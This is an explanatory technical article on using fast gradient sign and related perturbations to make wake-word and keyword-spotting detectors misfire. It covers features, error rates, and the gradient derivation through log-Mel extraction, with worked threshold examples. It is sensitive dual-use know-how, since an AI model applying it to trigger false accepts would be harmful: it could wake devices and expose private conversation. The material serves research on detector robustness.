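# Fast gradient sign perturbations of speech: causing false accepts and false rejects in wake-word and keyword-spotting systems

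## How a wake-word detector decides and how it errs

A wake-word detector is a small speech recogniser that runs all the time on a phone, watch or smart speaker and activates the device when somebody says a set phrase, such as "Hey Siri" or "OK Google". It is a type of keyword spotter, a model that decides whether one of a few chosen words occurs in an audio stream. The fast gradient sign method, which researchers devised for image classifiers, calculates a small change to a neural network's input that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Applied to speech, such a change can make a detector miss the wake phrase (a false reject) or activate the device when nobody has said it (a false accept). Detectors also make both errors without an attack, and engineers had ways of counting them long before anyone caused them deliberately.

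The detector runs on the device because sending everything a microphone picks up to a server would drain the battery and expose private conversation (Garai and Samui, 2025, *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*). It uses little memory and power, and the device streams audio to the cloud only after a detection.

### From microphone to score

An iPhone's microphone turns each second of sound into 16,000 samples, according to Apple's article on the "Hey Siri" detector. A detector then cuts the stream into short overlapping pieces called frames. *Automatic Gain Control and Multi-style Training for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, by Prabhavalkar, Alvarez and colleagues, describes a Google detector that uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. At Apple's sampling rate, each frame would hold 400 samples, and one second of sound would yield 98 full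 frames.

For every frame, a Fourier transform measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The detector adds up this energy within bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing divides them (the Mel scale), and takes the logarithm of each sum. This produces a table of log-Mel features, with time along one side and frequency along the other. With the 40 bands of the Google detector, one second becomes 98 × 40 = 3,920 numbers. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, found that features of this family are by far the most common input of keyword spotters. The systems it reviewed used from 20 to 128 bands, and the choice made little difference unless the resolution was very poor. Most systems also rescale the features to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a change of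 0.1 to a rescaled feature is a tenth of a standard deviation and does not correspond to a fixed change in loudness.

A neural network then reads the table piece by piece. In Google's baseline system it takes the current frame together with the 30 before it and the 10 after it, 1,640 numbers in all. (The ten later frames cost a tenth of a second of delay, which is why there are fewer of them.) Three hidden layers of 128 units follow. The last layer gives one raw number, the logit, for each class: one class for every word of the phrase and one "filler" class for everything else. A function called softmax turns the logits z into posterior probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

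p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_N)]

The posterior for a keyword class is the network's estimate of the probability that this stretch of sound belongs to the keyword. A new estimate arrives with every frame, a hundred times a second, and the sequence is jumpy. Detectors therefore usually average it. The plainest case is the "Hey Snips" detector of Coucke, Chlieh and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient keyword spotting using dilated convolutions and gating*, which has a single keyword posterior y and averages it over the last L = 30 frames:

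s(t) = [y(t − L + 1) + … + y(t)] / L

The device wakes when the smoothed score s(t) exceeds a threshold. If the posterior is 0.9 in 24 of the 30 frames and 0.1 in the other six, the score is 0.74, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 fires and one with a threshold of 0.8 does not. A single frame with a posterior of 1 among zeros raises the score only to 0.03. Smoothing therefore protects against brief glitches, and a disturbance must affect many of the 30 frames to change the decision.

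Other detectors compute their score differently, but they all compare a single number with a threshold. For phrases of several words, Prabhavalkar and colleagues smooth each word's posterior separately, find the largest product of these values within a 100-frame window with the words in the right order, and take its nth root, where n is the number of words. Requiring the right word order by itself cut false alarms significantly in their pilot experiments. Apple's network distinguishes about twenty speech sounds, and the detector adds up their log scores along the best path through the phrase, so the total peaks just after the speaker finishes. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based End-to-End Models for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, omit the smoothing. Their network learns how much weight to give each frame and produces one posterior for the whole window.

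Since neighbouring windows overlap, one spoken keyword can push the score over the threshold several times. A short lockout after each firing stops the detector from firing again on the same keyword. *Max-Pooling Loss Training of Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2017) uses a lockout of 40 frames, which is 0.4 seconds if a frame comes every 10 milliseconds, and counts any extra firing on the same keyword as an error.

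Much research skips the final smoothing and threshold. In what López-Espejo and colleagues call non-streaming mode, the network receives separate clips of about a second, each containing one word, and picks the class with the highest posterior. They note in their survey that performance in this mode seems to correlate closely with performance on continuous audio, which makes the shortcut reasonable for comparing ordinary models. The correlation does not establish whether the shortcut is still reasonable when someone has tampered with the input.

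### The two errors and the threshold

A false accept, or false alarm, occurs when the detector fires although nobody spoke the keyword. Apple gives "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as phrases that can set off "Hey Siri". A false reject occurs when somebody does speak the keyword and the detector stays silent, which happens more often in a moving car or on a busy pavement. The false reject rate is a simple share:

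FRR = keywords missed / keywords spoken

For the false accept rate two definitions are in use, and they are easy to confuse:

FAR per clip = clips without the keyword on which the detector fires / all clips without the keyword

FAR per hour = false accepts / hours of audio without the keyword

Apple uses the hourly version and points out that FAR and FRR then have different units, so there is no "equal error rate" at which the two coincide. The per-clip figure can also make a detector seem better than it is. A model that fires wrongly on 0.1 percent of one-second clips would wake the device by mistake three or four times an hour, because an hour contains 3,600 such clips.

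Plain accuracy is an even worse measure, because almost all the audio a wake-word detector receives is something other than its keyword. López-Espejo and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that both score 80 percent on the same short sequence of words. One finds half the keywords and makes an occasional false alarm, while the other always outputs "no keyword".

Raising the threshold lowers FAR but raises FRR, because fewer stray sounds score high enough to trigger the detector, but so do fewer mumbled or distant keywords. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Plotting FRR against FAR across all thresholds gives the detection error trade-off (DET) curve. A better model has a curve closer to the corner where both errors are zero. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its existing curve, and the point the designer chooses is the operating point.

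An FRR therefore means little without its FAR. Coucke and colleagues set their detector's threshold to give 0.5 false alarms per hour. It missed 0.12 percent of clean "Hey Snips" recordings and 1.60 percent when they added music and noise 5 decibels below the speech. At the same false-alarm rate, an older type of recurrent network missed 2.09 percent of the clean recordings and 11.21 percent of the noisy ones. Shan and colleagues report an FRR of 1.02 percent at one false alarm per hour for a four-syllable Mandarin phrase. These figures do not show which team's detector is better, because the phrases, recordings and operating points all differ. The smallest figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because the clean "Hey Snips" test set has 2,588 keyword recordings and 0.12 percent of them is three misses.

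Another weakness of measuring false alarms per hour is that the rate depends on the type of audio. Prabhavalkar and colleagues used about 100,000 voice-search recordings to set a threshold that gave one false alarm per hour of speech. At that threshold, their baseline produced one false alarm in 25.6 hours of music and one in 45.7 hours of background noise. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) measured its rate on 924 hours of television sound. Apple aims for rates as low as one false alarm a week and says that it needs thousands of hours of recordings to estimate them. At one a week, 924 hours would contain only five or six false alarms, too few to tell a good detector from a slightly worse one.

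### Why designers fix the false-alarm rate first

A missed keyword is a nuisance, and the user says it again. After a false accept, an assistant of the usual design begins to stream whatever people in the room are saying to a company's server. López-Espejo and colleagues give this as the reason why a false alarm typically costs significantly more than a miss. One measure that they describe, the term-weighted value, puts a number on the difference:

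TWV = 1 − (FRR + β × FAR), with FAR per clip

A common value of β is 999.9, which makes a rise of 0.1 percentage points in FAR count as much as missing nearly every keyword. Few product teams would defend that exact ratio, but there is no dispute that false alarms should count more than misses. Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues at Samsung (2023), in *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up*, call reducing false alarms one of the most challenging parts of designing a keyword spotter. They cut false alarms by a factor of up to eight by making the model decide first whether the sound is speech, then whether it resembles a keyword, and only then which keyword it is.

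The usual procedure is to choose a tolerable number of false alarms per hour, find the threshold that produces it on a large set of recordings without the keyword, and accept the resulting false reject rate (FRR). This controls false alarms in familiar conditions, but misses can increase in harder ones. In the Google experiments by Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the baseline detector, set to one false alarm per hour of speech, missed 6.34 percent of clean keywords. It missed 46.36 percent when they simulated a speaker one metre from the microphone. Automatic gain control, which amplifies the signal when it appears to contain speech, reduced that to 10.72 percent. These misses occurred without any attack, so any miss rate reported under attack needs a miss rate without one for comparison.

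Commercial devices use more than a single score and a fixed threshold. On the iPhone that Apple's "Hey Siri" article describes, a very small network processes the audio first and triggers a larger one, which checks the same sound again. If the phone accepts the phrase, the main recogniser on Apple's server checks it once more and can send the phone back to sleep. When a score falls just below the threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user repeats the phrase. Apple's later account of the voice trigger in iOS 17 also describes a first stage that misses few true keywords, followed by a stricter checker, and adds models that use the whole utterance to judge whether the user was addressing Siri. On recent hardware all of this runs on the device, so a first-stage false alarm is less likely to send audio to a server. A sound that the first stage wrongly accepts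 must still pass the later checks to wake the phone. The later stages cannot correct a false reject by the first stage, because the discarded audio never reaches them.

### Changes made on purpose

Noise and distance alter a detector's input by accident, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For a wake-word detector, the input is a query, a piece of audio with or without the keyword. The attacker wants either a recording of the keyword that the detector fails to detect or another sound that triggers it. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can use them to calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input value. An attacker who has only the finished device has to guess or work on a substitute model.

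The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is about the simplest use of white-box access. It moves every input value once by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Garai and Samui mention that FGSM can also generate synthetic audio for training keyword spotters to cope better with varied acoustic conditions.

The designer tunes the detector's threshold on ordinary recordings to give an agreed number of false alarms per hour. The threshold then stays fixed, and a calculated change to the input audio can move the score across it in either direction, causing a false accept or a false reject. How much does such a change raise the rate of each error, and what can we conclude from that about the detectors people use?

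## Moving the gradient-sign step from images to speech features

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers had recently found that changes too small to see could make image classifiers fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this happens because deep networks are too linear, rather than too non-linear as some had suspected, and that a plain linear model with enough inputs has the same weakness.

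### One step on every input value

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker adds a small change δ to each value, the sum changes by

w_1·δ_1 + w_2·δ_2 + … + w_n·δ_n

Suppose an attacker can change each input value by at most epsilon (ε). To increase the weighted sum the most, the attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n, so the effect increases with the number of inputs even though the limit on each value stays the same.

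If each of the 3,920 log-Mel features of one second of sound has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing one feature by ε = 0.1 moves the weighted sum by 0.001. Changing every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the sum lowers it by 3.92. If the sum is the logit of a two-class detector, a fall from 2 to −1.92 takes the keyword's posterior from 0.88 to 0.13. When the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel. Their expected total is zero and its typical size is only about 0.06, so a detector can cope well with random noise and still fail under a calculated change of the same size per feature.

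A neural network has no single weight for each input, but its loss J has a slope g_i with respect to each input value, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. For small changes,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g_1·δ_1 + … + g_n·δ_n

Each product depends on its own δ alone, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The most that value i can contribute is ε times the size of its slope, and it contributes that much when δ_i = ε · sign(g_i). For the whole input this gives the formula of the method:

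x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and ∇_x J for the gradient of J with respect to x. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds this gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

The gradient-sign step moves a value with a slope of 0.001 as far as one with a slope of 3. This is the right choice only when the limit applies to each value separately, so that holding the first value still would not let the attacker move the second any further. Under a limit on the sum of the squared changes, the best step would follow the gradient itself, and most of the change would go to the few values with the steepest slopes. A separate limit on each value has some justification for images, because many files store a pixel value in 8 bits, and Goodfellow and colleagues reason that a classifier should ignore differences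 smaller than that precision. It is harder to justify for speech features, since a listener does not judge them one by one.

In one of the original experiments, a logistic regression classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99 percent, although people can still read digits altered by that much. Because the model is linear, no other change within that limit raises the loss more.

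The linear explanation is only an approximation for a deep network, because the slopes change as the input moves. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that inputs and their FGSM versions did not lie in the same linear region of the network. The slopes changed more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM works, although the linear argument that led to it does not describe these networks very well.

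An attacker can allow for the changing slopes by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it, repeats the update

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇_x J(θ, x(t), y))]

where α is the size of one step and Π brings the input back within the permitted total change. For the limit used by FGSM, that means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from its original. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), attackers usually start from a random point within the limit and choose an α smaller than ε. A single step of size ε from the original input is FGSM again.

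On two sets of images, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and that runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at very similar values. They inferred that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. PGD has since become the standard test of a defence. FGSM is an easier test, so withstanding it alone is weak evidence that a model is robust.

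### How the label picks the error

The formula contains the correct label y, and for a detector this label determines which error the step can cause. Let p be the posterior for the keyword. The usual loss is −ln p if the query contains the keyword and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The slopes of these two losses have opposite signs at every input value, which gives two versions of the step:

Keyword query: x' = x − ε · sign(∇_x p)

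Non-keyword query: x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x p)

The step lowers the posterior on a keyword query, which can cause a false reject, and raises it on any other query, which can cause a false accept.

Both are untargeted steps, which means that they raise the loss of the correct label without saying what should replace it. A targeted step names a wrong label t and lowers its loss:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, t))

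Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that an attacker can switch between the untargeted and targeted forms by swapping the label and changing the sign of the loss. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the two forms give the same step.

Untargeted and targeted steps differ when a detector has several keywords. Suppose its classes are "up", "down" and filler. An untargeted step on a recording of "up" may change the output to "down". An accuracy test would count this as an error, but the detector still reports a keyword. An attacker who wants a false reject must therefore target the filler class.

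For a false accept from other speech, the correct label is the filler class f, and the softmax formula gives the slope of its loss as

Σ_k p_k · (∂z_k/∂x_i − ∂z_f/∂x_i)

where z are the logits and the sum runs over the keywords. Each keyword counts in proportion to its present posterior, so the untargeted step mostly favours the one that the sound already resembles. This is enough if any activation will do. To get "down" from a sound closer to "up", the attacker must make "down" the target. A phrase of several words needs still more: Google's detector looks for its words in the right order, so the attacker has to decide which frames should resemble "OK" and which "Google".

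### Where to apply the step

An image classifier reads the same pixels a person sees. A keyword spotter usually extracts features from the sound before the network processes it, so an attacker can apply the gradient-sign step to the waveform's samples, the log-Mel features, or the cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). MFCCs are computed by applying a cosine transform to each frame's log-Mel energies and keeping only the first few results. *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2017) gives 13 to 39 numbers per frame as typical.

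Changing the features is easier than changing the audio because the gradient only has to be computed back to the network's input. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, use changed features as training data for speech recognisers. Features can't be played through a loudspeaker, so an attacker who wanted to use them directly would have to alter the device's memory between the feature extractor and the network. The attack's success rate therefore measures the vulnerability of the network alone.

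Perturbing the waveform requires propagating the gradient back through the feature extractor too. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, January 2018) said there was no efficient way to do this with MFCCs and searched for perturbations without gradients. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, January 2018) did it on a speech recogniser. Every stage of the feature extractor has an ordinary derivative. The table below uses the settings of *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022): 400-sample frames, a new frame every 160 samples and a 512-point Fourier transform. In the formulas, h is the window that fades each frame in and out, A and φ are the magnitude and phase of a Fourier coefficient, and M_b[k] is the weight of frequency k in Mel band b.

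| Stage | Forward calculation | Factor on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | x_m[n] = h[n] · x[160m + n] | h[n] |
| Fourier magnitude | P_m[k] = A_m[k]² | 2A_m[k] · cos(2πkn/512 + φ_m[k]) |
| Mel filtering | E_m[b] = Σ_k M_b[k] · P_m[k] | M_b[k] |
| Logarithm | F_m[b] = ln E_m[b] | 1 / E_m[b] |

Backpropagation through the network gives G_m[b], the slope of the loss with respect to each log-Mel feature. The attacker multiplies it by the factors from the bottom of the table to the top and adds up the results:

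∂J/∂x[s] = Σ_m Σ_k Σ_b G_m[b] · (1/E_m[b]) · M_b[k] · 2A_m[k] · cos(2πkn/512 + φ_m[k]) · h[n], with n = s − 160m

The sum over m covers the two or three frames that contain sample s. The calculation fails only in perfect silence, where the logarithm is undefined, and adding a small constant to the energy prevents this. The step on the waveform is the sign of each result multiplied by ε.

Because of the cosine factor, adding a wave in phase with the one already present raises the energy at that frequency, and adding one in the opposite phase lowers it. The attack therefore uses phase, although the network never receives it. The division by E matters more, because it makes the slope of a band's log energy with respect to its amplitude inversely proportional to that amplitude. A faint added sound therefore hardly changes a loud band but can change a quiet one a lot. If the network is about equally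 sensitive to all bands, the quiet ones will largely determine the sign at each sample.

Measurements of waveform attacks are consistent with this. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* compares a recording before and after an attack and finds extra energy in the quiet background and at high frequencies. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) reports that an untargeted PGD attack on the waveform changed some Mel bands more than others. FGSM on log-Mel features changes every band by the same amount. The input to the same network can therefore change quite differently depending on whether the attacker applies the step to the waveform or to the features, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

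### What epsilon measures

The units of ε are those of whatever the attacker changes. If the features are natural logarithms of energy, adding 0.1 multiplies the energy in any band and frame by e^0.1, or about 1.105, a rise of 0.43 decibels. A band with an energy of 1,000,000 then gains about 105,000, while a band with an energy of 100 gains about 10. Raising the quiet band from 100 to 10,000, which a faint hiss could do, would take an ε of 4.6. A small step on log-Mel features therefore cannot fill the quiet parts of a recording with sound, as a waveform attack can.

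The size of ε in decibels also depends on the type of logarithm. An ε of 0.1 is 1 decibel if the features are base-10 logarithms of energy, and 0.87 decibels if they are natural logarithms of amplitude. If the features are normalised, ε is measured in standard deviations, so its size in decibels depends on how much each band varied in the training data. The following table compares the options for one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, with 98 frames and 40 bands.

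| What the step changes | Values per second | Meaning of ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples between −1 and 1 | 16,000 | A tenth of the largest possible amplitude |
| Log-Mel features (natural log of energy) | 3,920 | 0.43 dB in every band |
| The same, normalised, for a band with a standard deviation of 2 | 3,920 | 0.87 dB |
| 13 cepstral coefficients per frame, without rescaling | 1,274 | About 0.25 dB on average, uneven across bands |

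(The last figure is a root-mean-square average and assumes a cosine transform that preserves lengths.) An ε of 0.1 is tiny in one row and a loud noise in another, so epsilons from two experiments can be compared only after they are converted to the same units.

Even on the waveform, ε does not say how audible the change is. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest change with the largest sample of the recording:

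distortion in dB = 20 · log10(max |δ| / max |x|)

For one FGSM step, the largest change is ε. With ε = 0.01, a recording that peaks at 0.5 has a distortion of −34 dB, and a quiet one that peaks at 0.05 has a distortion of −14 dB, which is much easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner concede that this measure may not be perfect. It doesn't account for pitch or timing, for instance, and the same hiss is more noticeable during a pause than under a vowel.

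### From a changed table back to sound

An attacker who has changed the features still has to find a sound that produces them, and there may be none. Neighbouring frames share 240 of their 400 samples, but FGSM may raise a band in one frame and lower it in the next as if the frames were independent. One second of sound has 16,000 samples but yields a full table of 98 × 257 = 25,186 Fourier magnitudes, so nearly all tables of that size correspond to no sound. A log-Mel table has fewer values than the sound has samples, so an exact match is conceivable but not guaranteed. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) noted in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* that changes to magnitude frames require special care if the result is to be valid audio.

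The table also lacks the phase. An attacker who started from a recording can save its phase and combine it with the changed magnitudes. Otherwise, the Griffin-Lim algorithm estimates a phase. It guesses one, builds a waveform, computes the Fourier transform of that waveform, keeps the new phase, puts the desired magnitudes back and repeats. With a log-Mel table, the attacker first has to estimate the magnitudes, because 40 band energies do not determine 257 magnitudes.

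The rebuilt waveform then has to go through the feature extractor again, and the detector has to be run on the recomputed features. Otherwise, the experiment may have fooled the network with an input that no microphone could deliver. The experiment also needs a control, a recording rebuilt in the same way without any attack, because *WaveGuard* (2021) found that rebuilding audio from its Mel spectrogram distorted it enough to change the features that a recogniser computed from it. *WaveGuard* uses such rebuilding as a defence.

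Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, carried out this sequence on music. They applied FGSM to Fourier spectrograms of clips from ten genres, which cut the spectrogram network's accuracy from 75.64 to 16.76 percent. They then rebuilt the waveforms with the saved phase and tested them on a second network, which reads raw audio. Its accuracy was 77.99 percent on the original clips, 78.29 percent on clips rebuilt without an attack and 27.91 percent on the attacked clips. Rebuilding alone therefore did not reduce accuracy, and most of the attack's effect remained after rebuilding, even on a network whose gradients the attack had not used.

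An iterated version of FGSM did more damage to the spectrogram network (9.89 percent accuracy) but less after the sound was rebuilt (33.35 percent). The results varied too much between runs for the second difference to mean much. Koerich and colleagues also attacked Mel spectrograms, but they did not test the rebuilt sound because it was very noisy even without an attack. Their success therefore does not extend to the kind of features most keyword spotters use.

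Pintor and colleagues did the same with a keyword spotter. Their network took ordinary spectrograms without Mel bands as input and chose among "up", "down", "left" and "right" with 99 percent accuracy. They changed the spectrograms with 200 steps of PGD, under a limit on the squared changes, rebuilt the waveforms with Griffin-Lim and computed the spectrograms again. Accuracy fell to zero, although they report that a person could still recognise the words perfectly. This is good evidence that a change to the features can survive the return to sound, but it does not show that a single-step change would. Because the network has four keywords and no filler class, it can only confuse one keyword with another, not miss a keyword by staying silent or fire on other speech.

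Cepstral coefficients discard the most information, and the loss is audible. Gong and Poellabauer played speech rebuilt from unattacked MFCCs to ten people, who called it natural in 6 percent of cases and identified the speaker's gender in 58 percent. When the same listeners heard recordings with an attack on the raw waveform, they called all of them natural and identified the gender in 98 percent of cases. Each listener heard only five recordings of each kind, but the difference is large enough to show in a small sample.

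### What single steps achieved on raw audio

Gong and Poellabauer changed the waveform directly, so they did not have to rebuild it from altered speech features. They attacked networks that classify a speaker's gender, emotion (angry or sad) or identity (one of four people), rather than the words spoken. Each recording lasted six seconds, or 96,000 samples.

Their main target, which they call WaveRNN, is a recurrent network that processes a recording in 40-millisecond frames, passes its internal state from each frame to the next and outputs one answer at the end. To find the slope for an early sample, backpropagation multiplies together one factor for every later frame. If each factor were 0.9, the product over 94 frames would be about 0.00005. In the trained network, the slopes for the first 60,000 samples were close to zero.

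Taking the sign does not solve this problem, even though it turns a minute slope into a full step. The predicted rise in the loss from each sample is ε times the size of its slope, so moving the early samples gains almost nothing. Numerical error can also make their signs unreliable. Gong and Poellabauer present vanishing gradients as inherent in recurrent networks. Their proof treats every factor as at most one, which overlooks the recurrent weights, but the slopes they plot for the trained network leave little doubt that its gradients do vanish.

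To avoid this problem, they trained WaveCNN, a substitute network without recurrence, calculated the changes on it and used them against both networks. The recordings had values from 0 to 1.

| Task | ε | WaveCNN error, before and after | WaveRNN error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% |
| Angry or sad | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% |
| Four speakers | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% |

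Guessing would give error rates of 50 percent on the first two tasks and 75 percent on the last. The changes hurt WaveRNN more than the network they were calculated for, probably because the two networks share the design of their early layers. Gong and Poellabauer applied the gradient-sign step twice, so these results are for a very short iterative attack rather than FGSM in the strict sense.

Vanishing gradients seem to be a much smaller obstacle to FGSM in a recurrent wake-word detector than in a recurrent network that gives a single output at the end. The 98 frames in a second of audio are enough for gradients to vanish, but a wake-word detector usually outputs a posterior for every frame. An attacker can sum the loss over all the frames, so every sample is close to an output that depends on it.

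Carlini and Wagner were more negative about single steps. They attacked DeepSpeech, which transcribes whole sentences, and counted a success only if the output matched a chosen phrase exactly. For one recording, they plotted the loss of the target phrase along the FGSM direction and along the direction of an adversarial example they had already found. Close to the original recording, the loss fell faster along the FGSM direction, but it levelled off well before the transcription matched the target phrase. The other direction did reach the target. They attribute this to the non-linear calculation of the cepstral features and the many recurrent steps that follow it.

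Carlini and Wagner also report that untargeted FGSM produces wrong transcriptions, though with more distortion than an optimised attack, so people overstate the result when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as proof that FGSM does not work on audio. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses audio adversarial examples to tell people from speech-recognising bots, also tries the untargeted step on raw waveforms. Attacking a keyword spotter falls somewhere between targeted and untargeted attacks on transcription. A false accept requires a particular outcome, as a targeted attack does, but that outcome is one of a few classes rather than a correctly spelled sentence.

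Carlini and Wagner's optimised attacks on DeepSpeech also suggest that causing a false reject of a spoken keyword should take a smaller change than causing a false accept in unrelated sound, if wake-word detectors behave similarly. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took a distortion below −45 dB, less than 0.6 percent of the recording's peak. Replacing one phrase with another took −31 dB on average. Turning classical music into a phrase took −20 dB, a tenth of the peak, and 20,000 iterations, compared with at most 5,000 in the basic version of the attack. The gap may be narrower for a wake-word detector, because the attack only has to move a score across a threshold, not produce a complete sentence.

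## What one step does to detection scores and thresholds

One gradient-sign step causes a false accept or a false reject when it moves the score across the threshold. For a linear detector, both the change in score and the distance to the threshold are easy to calculate. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers, and any measurement appears with the name of its source.

### How far the score moves

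Take the earlier linear detector, whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, and round its input up to 100 frames of 40 log-Mel bands, or 4,000 values. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, use inputs of this size for one of their keyword spotters and train it on perturbations of 0.1 to 0.4, so ε = 0.1 is a plausible step. Such a step changes the logit by

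4,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 4.0

| Query | Logit before | Posterior before | Logit after | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 3 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Other speech | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

If the detector fires above a posterior of 0.5, which is a logit of 0, the step causes a false reject in the first row and a false accept in the second. The smallest step that reaches the threshold is

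ε_min = |z − T| / (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

where z is the logit and T is the threshold, also as a logit. The sum of the weights' sizes is 40 here, so the keyword needs a step of 0.075 and the other speech needs 0.05. With a threshold at a posterior of 0.9, or a logit of 2.2, the keyword needs only 0.02 and the other speech needs 0.105. A strict threshold therefore makes false accepts harder to cause and false rejects easier, and designers who want few false alarms choose strict thresholds.

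Random changes of the same size typically move the logit by only about 0.06. The calculated step is 63 times as effective, which is about the square root of the number of inputs, 4,000. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers with d inputs, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the classifier's decision. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the result to other kinds of noise.

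These theorems measure the size of a change by the square root of the sum of its squared values. FGSM instead limits each value separately, so the factor reaches √d only when all the weights are the same size. If 400 weights were 0.1 or −0.1 and the rest were zero, the step would still move the logit by 4.0, but random signs would move it by about 0.2, so the factor would be 20.

Noise that changes many values together can move the logit more than independent random signs do. For example, a fan that raises ten bands by 0.1 throughout the second changes 1,000 values, and if their weights all have the same sign, the logit moves by 1.0. An attacker also doesn't need to get every sign right. With 60 percent of them correct, the step moves the linear detector's logit by 0.8, about 13 times the typical random shift. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives a related formula for noise that is mostly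 random. If an attacker can choose freely only within 250 randomly selected directions out of 4,000, the formula gives a required change about four times the minimum, compared with 63 times for purely random noise.

Training on random noise gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network with random changes of +ε or −ε on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 percent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 percent for the same type of network without that training.

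### From one score to error rates

A detector's error rates after the step depend on how many recordings score close enough to the threshold for the step to move them across it. Suppose keyword and non-keyword logits are normally distributed with means of 4 and −4, each with a standard deviation of 2. With the threshold at 0, each mean is two standard deviations away, so both error rates are 2.3 percent before the step.

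In the linear detector, the step lowers every keyword's logit by 40ε, so the keyword distribution shifts without changing shape. A step of 0.05 lowers its mean to 2 and raises the FRR to 16 percent, and a step of 0.1 lowers it to 0 and raises the FRR to 50 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, along with the FAR per clip on untouched audio.

| Threshold (logit) | FAR | FRR, no attack | FRR, shift of 2 | FRR, shift of 4 |
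|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| −2 | 16% | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16% |
| −4 | 50% | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The FAR column and any one FRR column give a DET curve. An attack on keywords raises FRR at every threshold but does not change FAR, so each point of the curve moves straight up. If the attack lowers keyword scores by 4, lowering the threshold from 0 to −4 brings the FRR back to 2.3 percent, but the detector then fires on half of all ordinary clips, even when nobody is attacking.

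Lowering the threshold can help if the classes start far enough apart that attacked keywords still score well above ordinary speech. With means of 8 and −8 instead, a shift of 4 would raise the FRR at threshold 0 from 0.003 percent to 2.3 percent, and moving the threshold to −2 would bring both error rates to 0.13 percent. If the two distributions overlap heavily after the attack, no threshold can keep both error rates low.

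If an attacker also raises the scores of other speech, moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the original example, a shift of 4 lowers the keyword mean to 0 and raises the non-keyword mean to 0. The two distributions then coincide, so at any threshold the detector fires equally often on attacked keywords and attacked non-keywords. A threshold of 4 would hold FAR on the attacked speech to 2.3 percent but would miss half of the untouched keywords.

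The starting threshold matters as much as the step. Treat an hour of other speech as 3,600 separate one-second clips. To allow one false alarm an hour, the example detector needs a threshold of about 2.9. It then misses 29 percent of keywords without an attack, 67 percent after a shift of 2 and 93 percent after a shift of 4. (A detector that missed 29 percent to begin with would be a poor product.)

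### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

In a real network, the gradient changes along the path of the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* compared the gradient at an original image with the gradients along the path to its FGSM version, and found an average difference of more than 250 percent in the image networks it tested. A prediction based on the first gradient can therefore be badly wrong. Doubling the step, which would double the change in a linear detector's score, may move a real network's score only a little further or even move it back.

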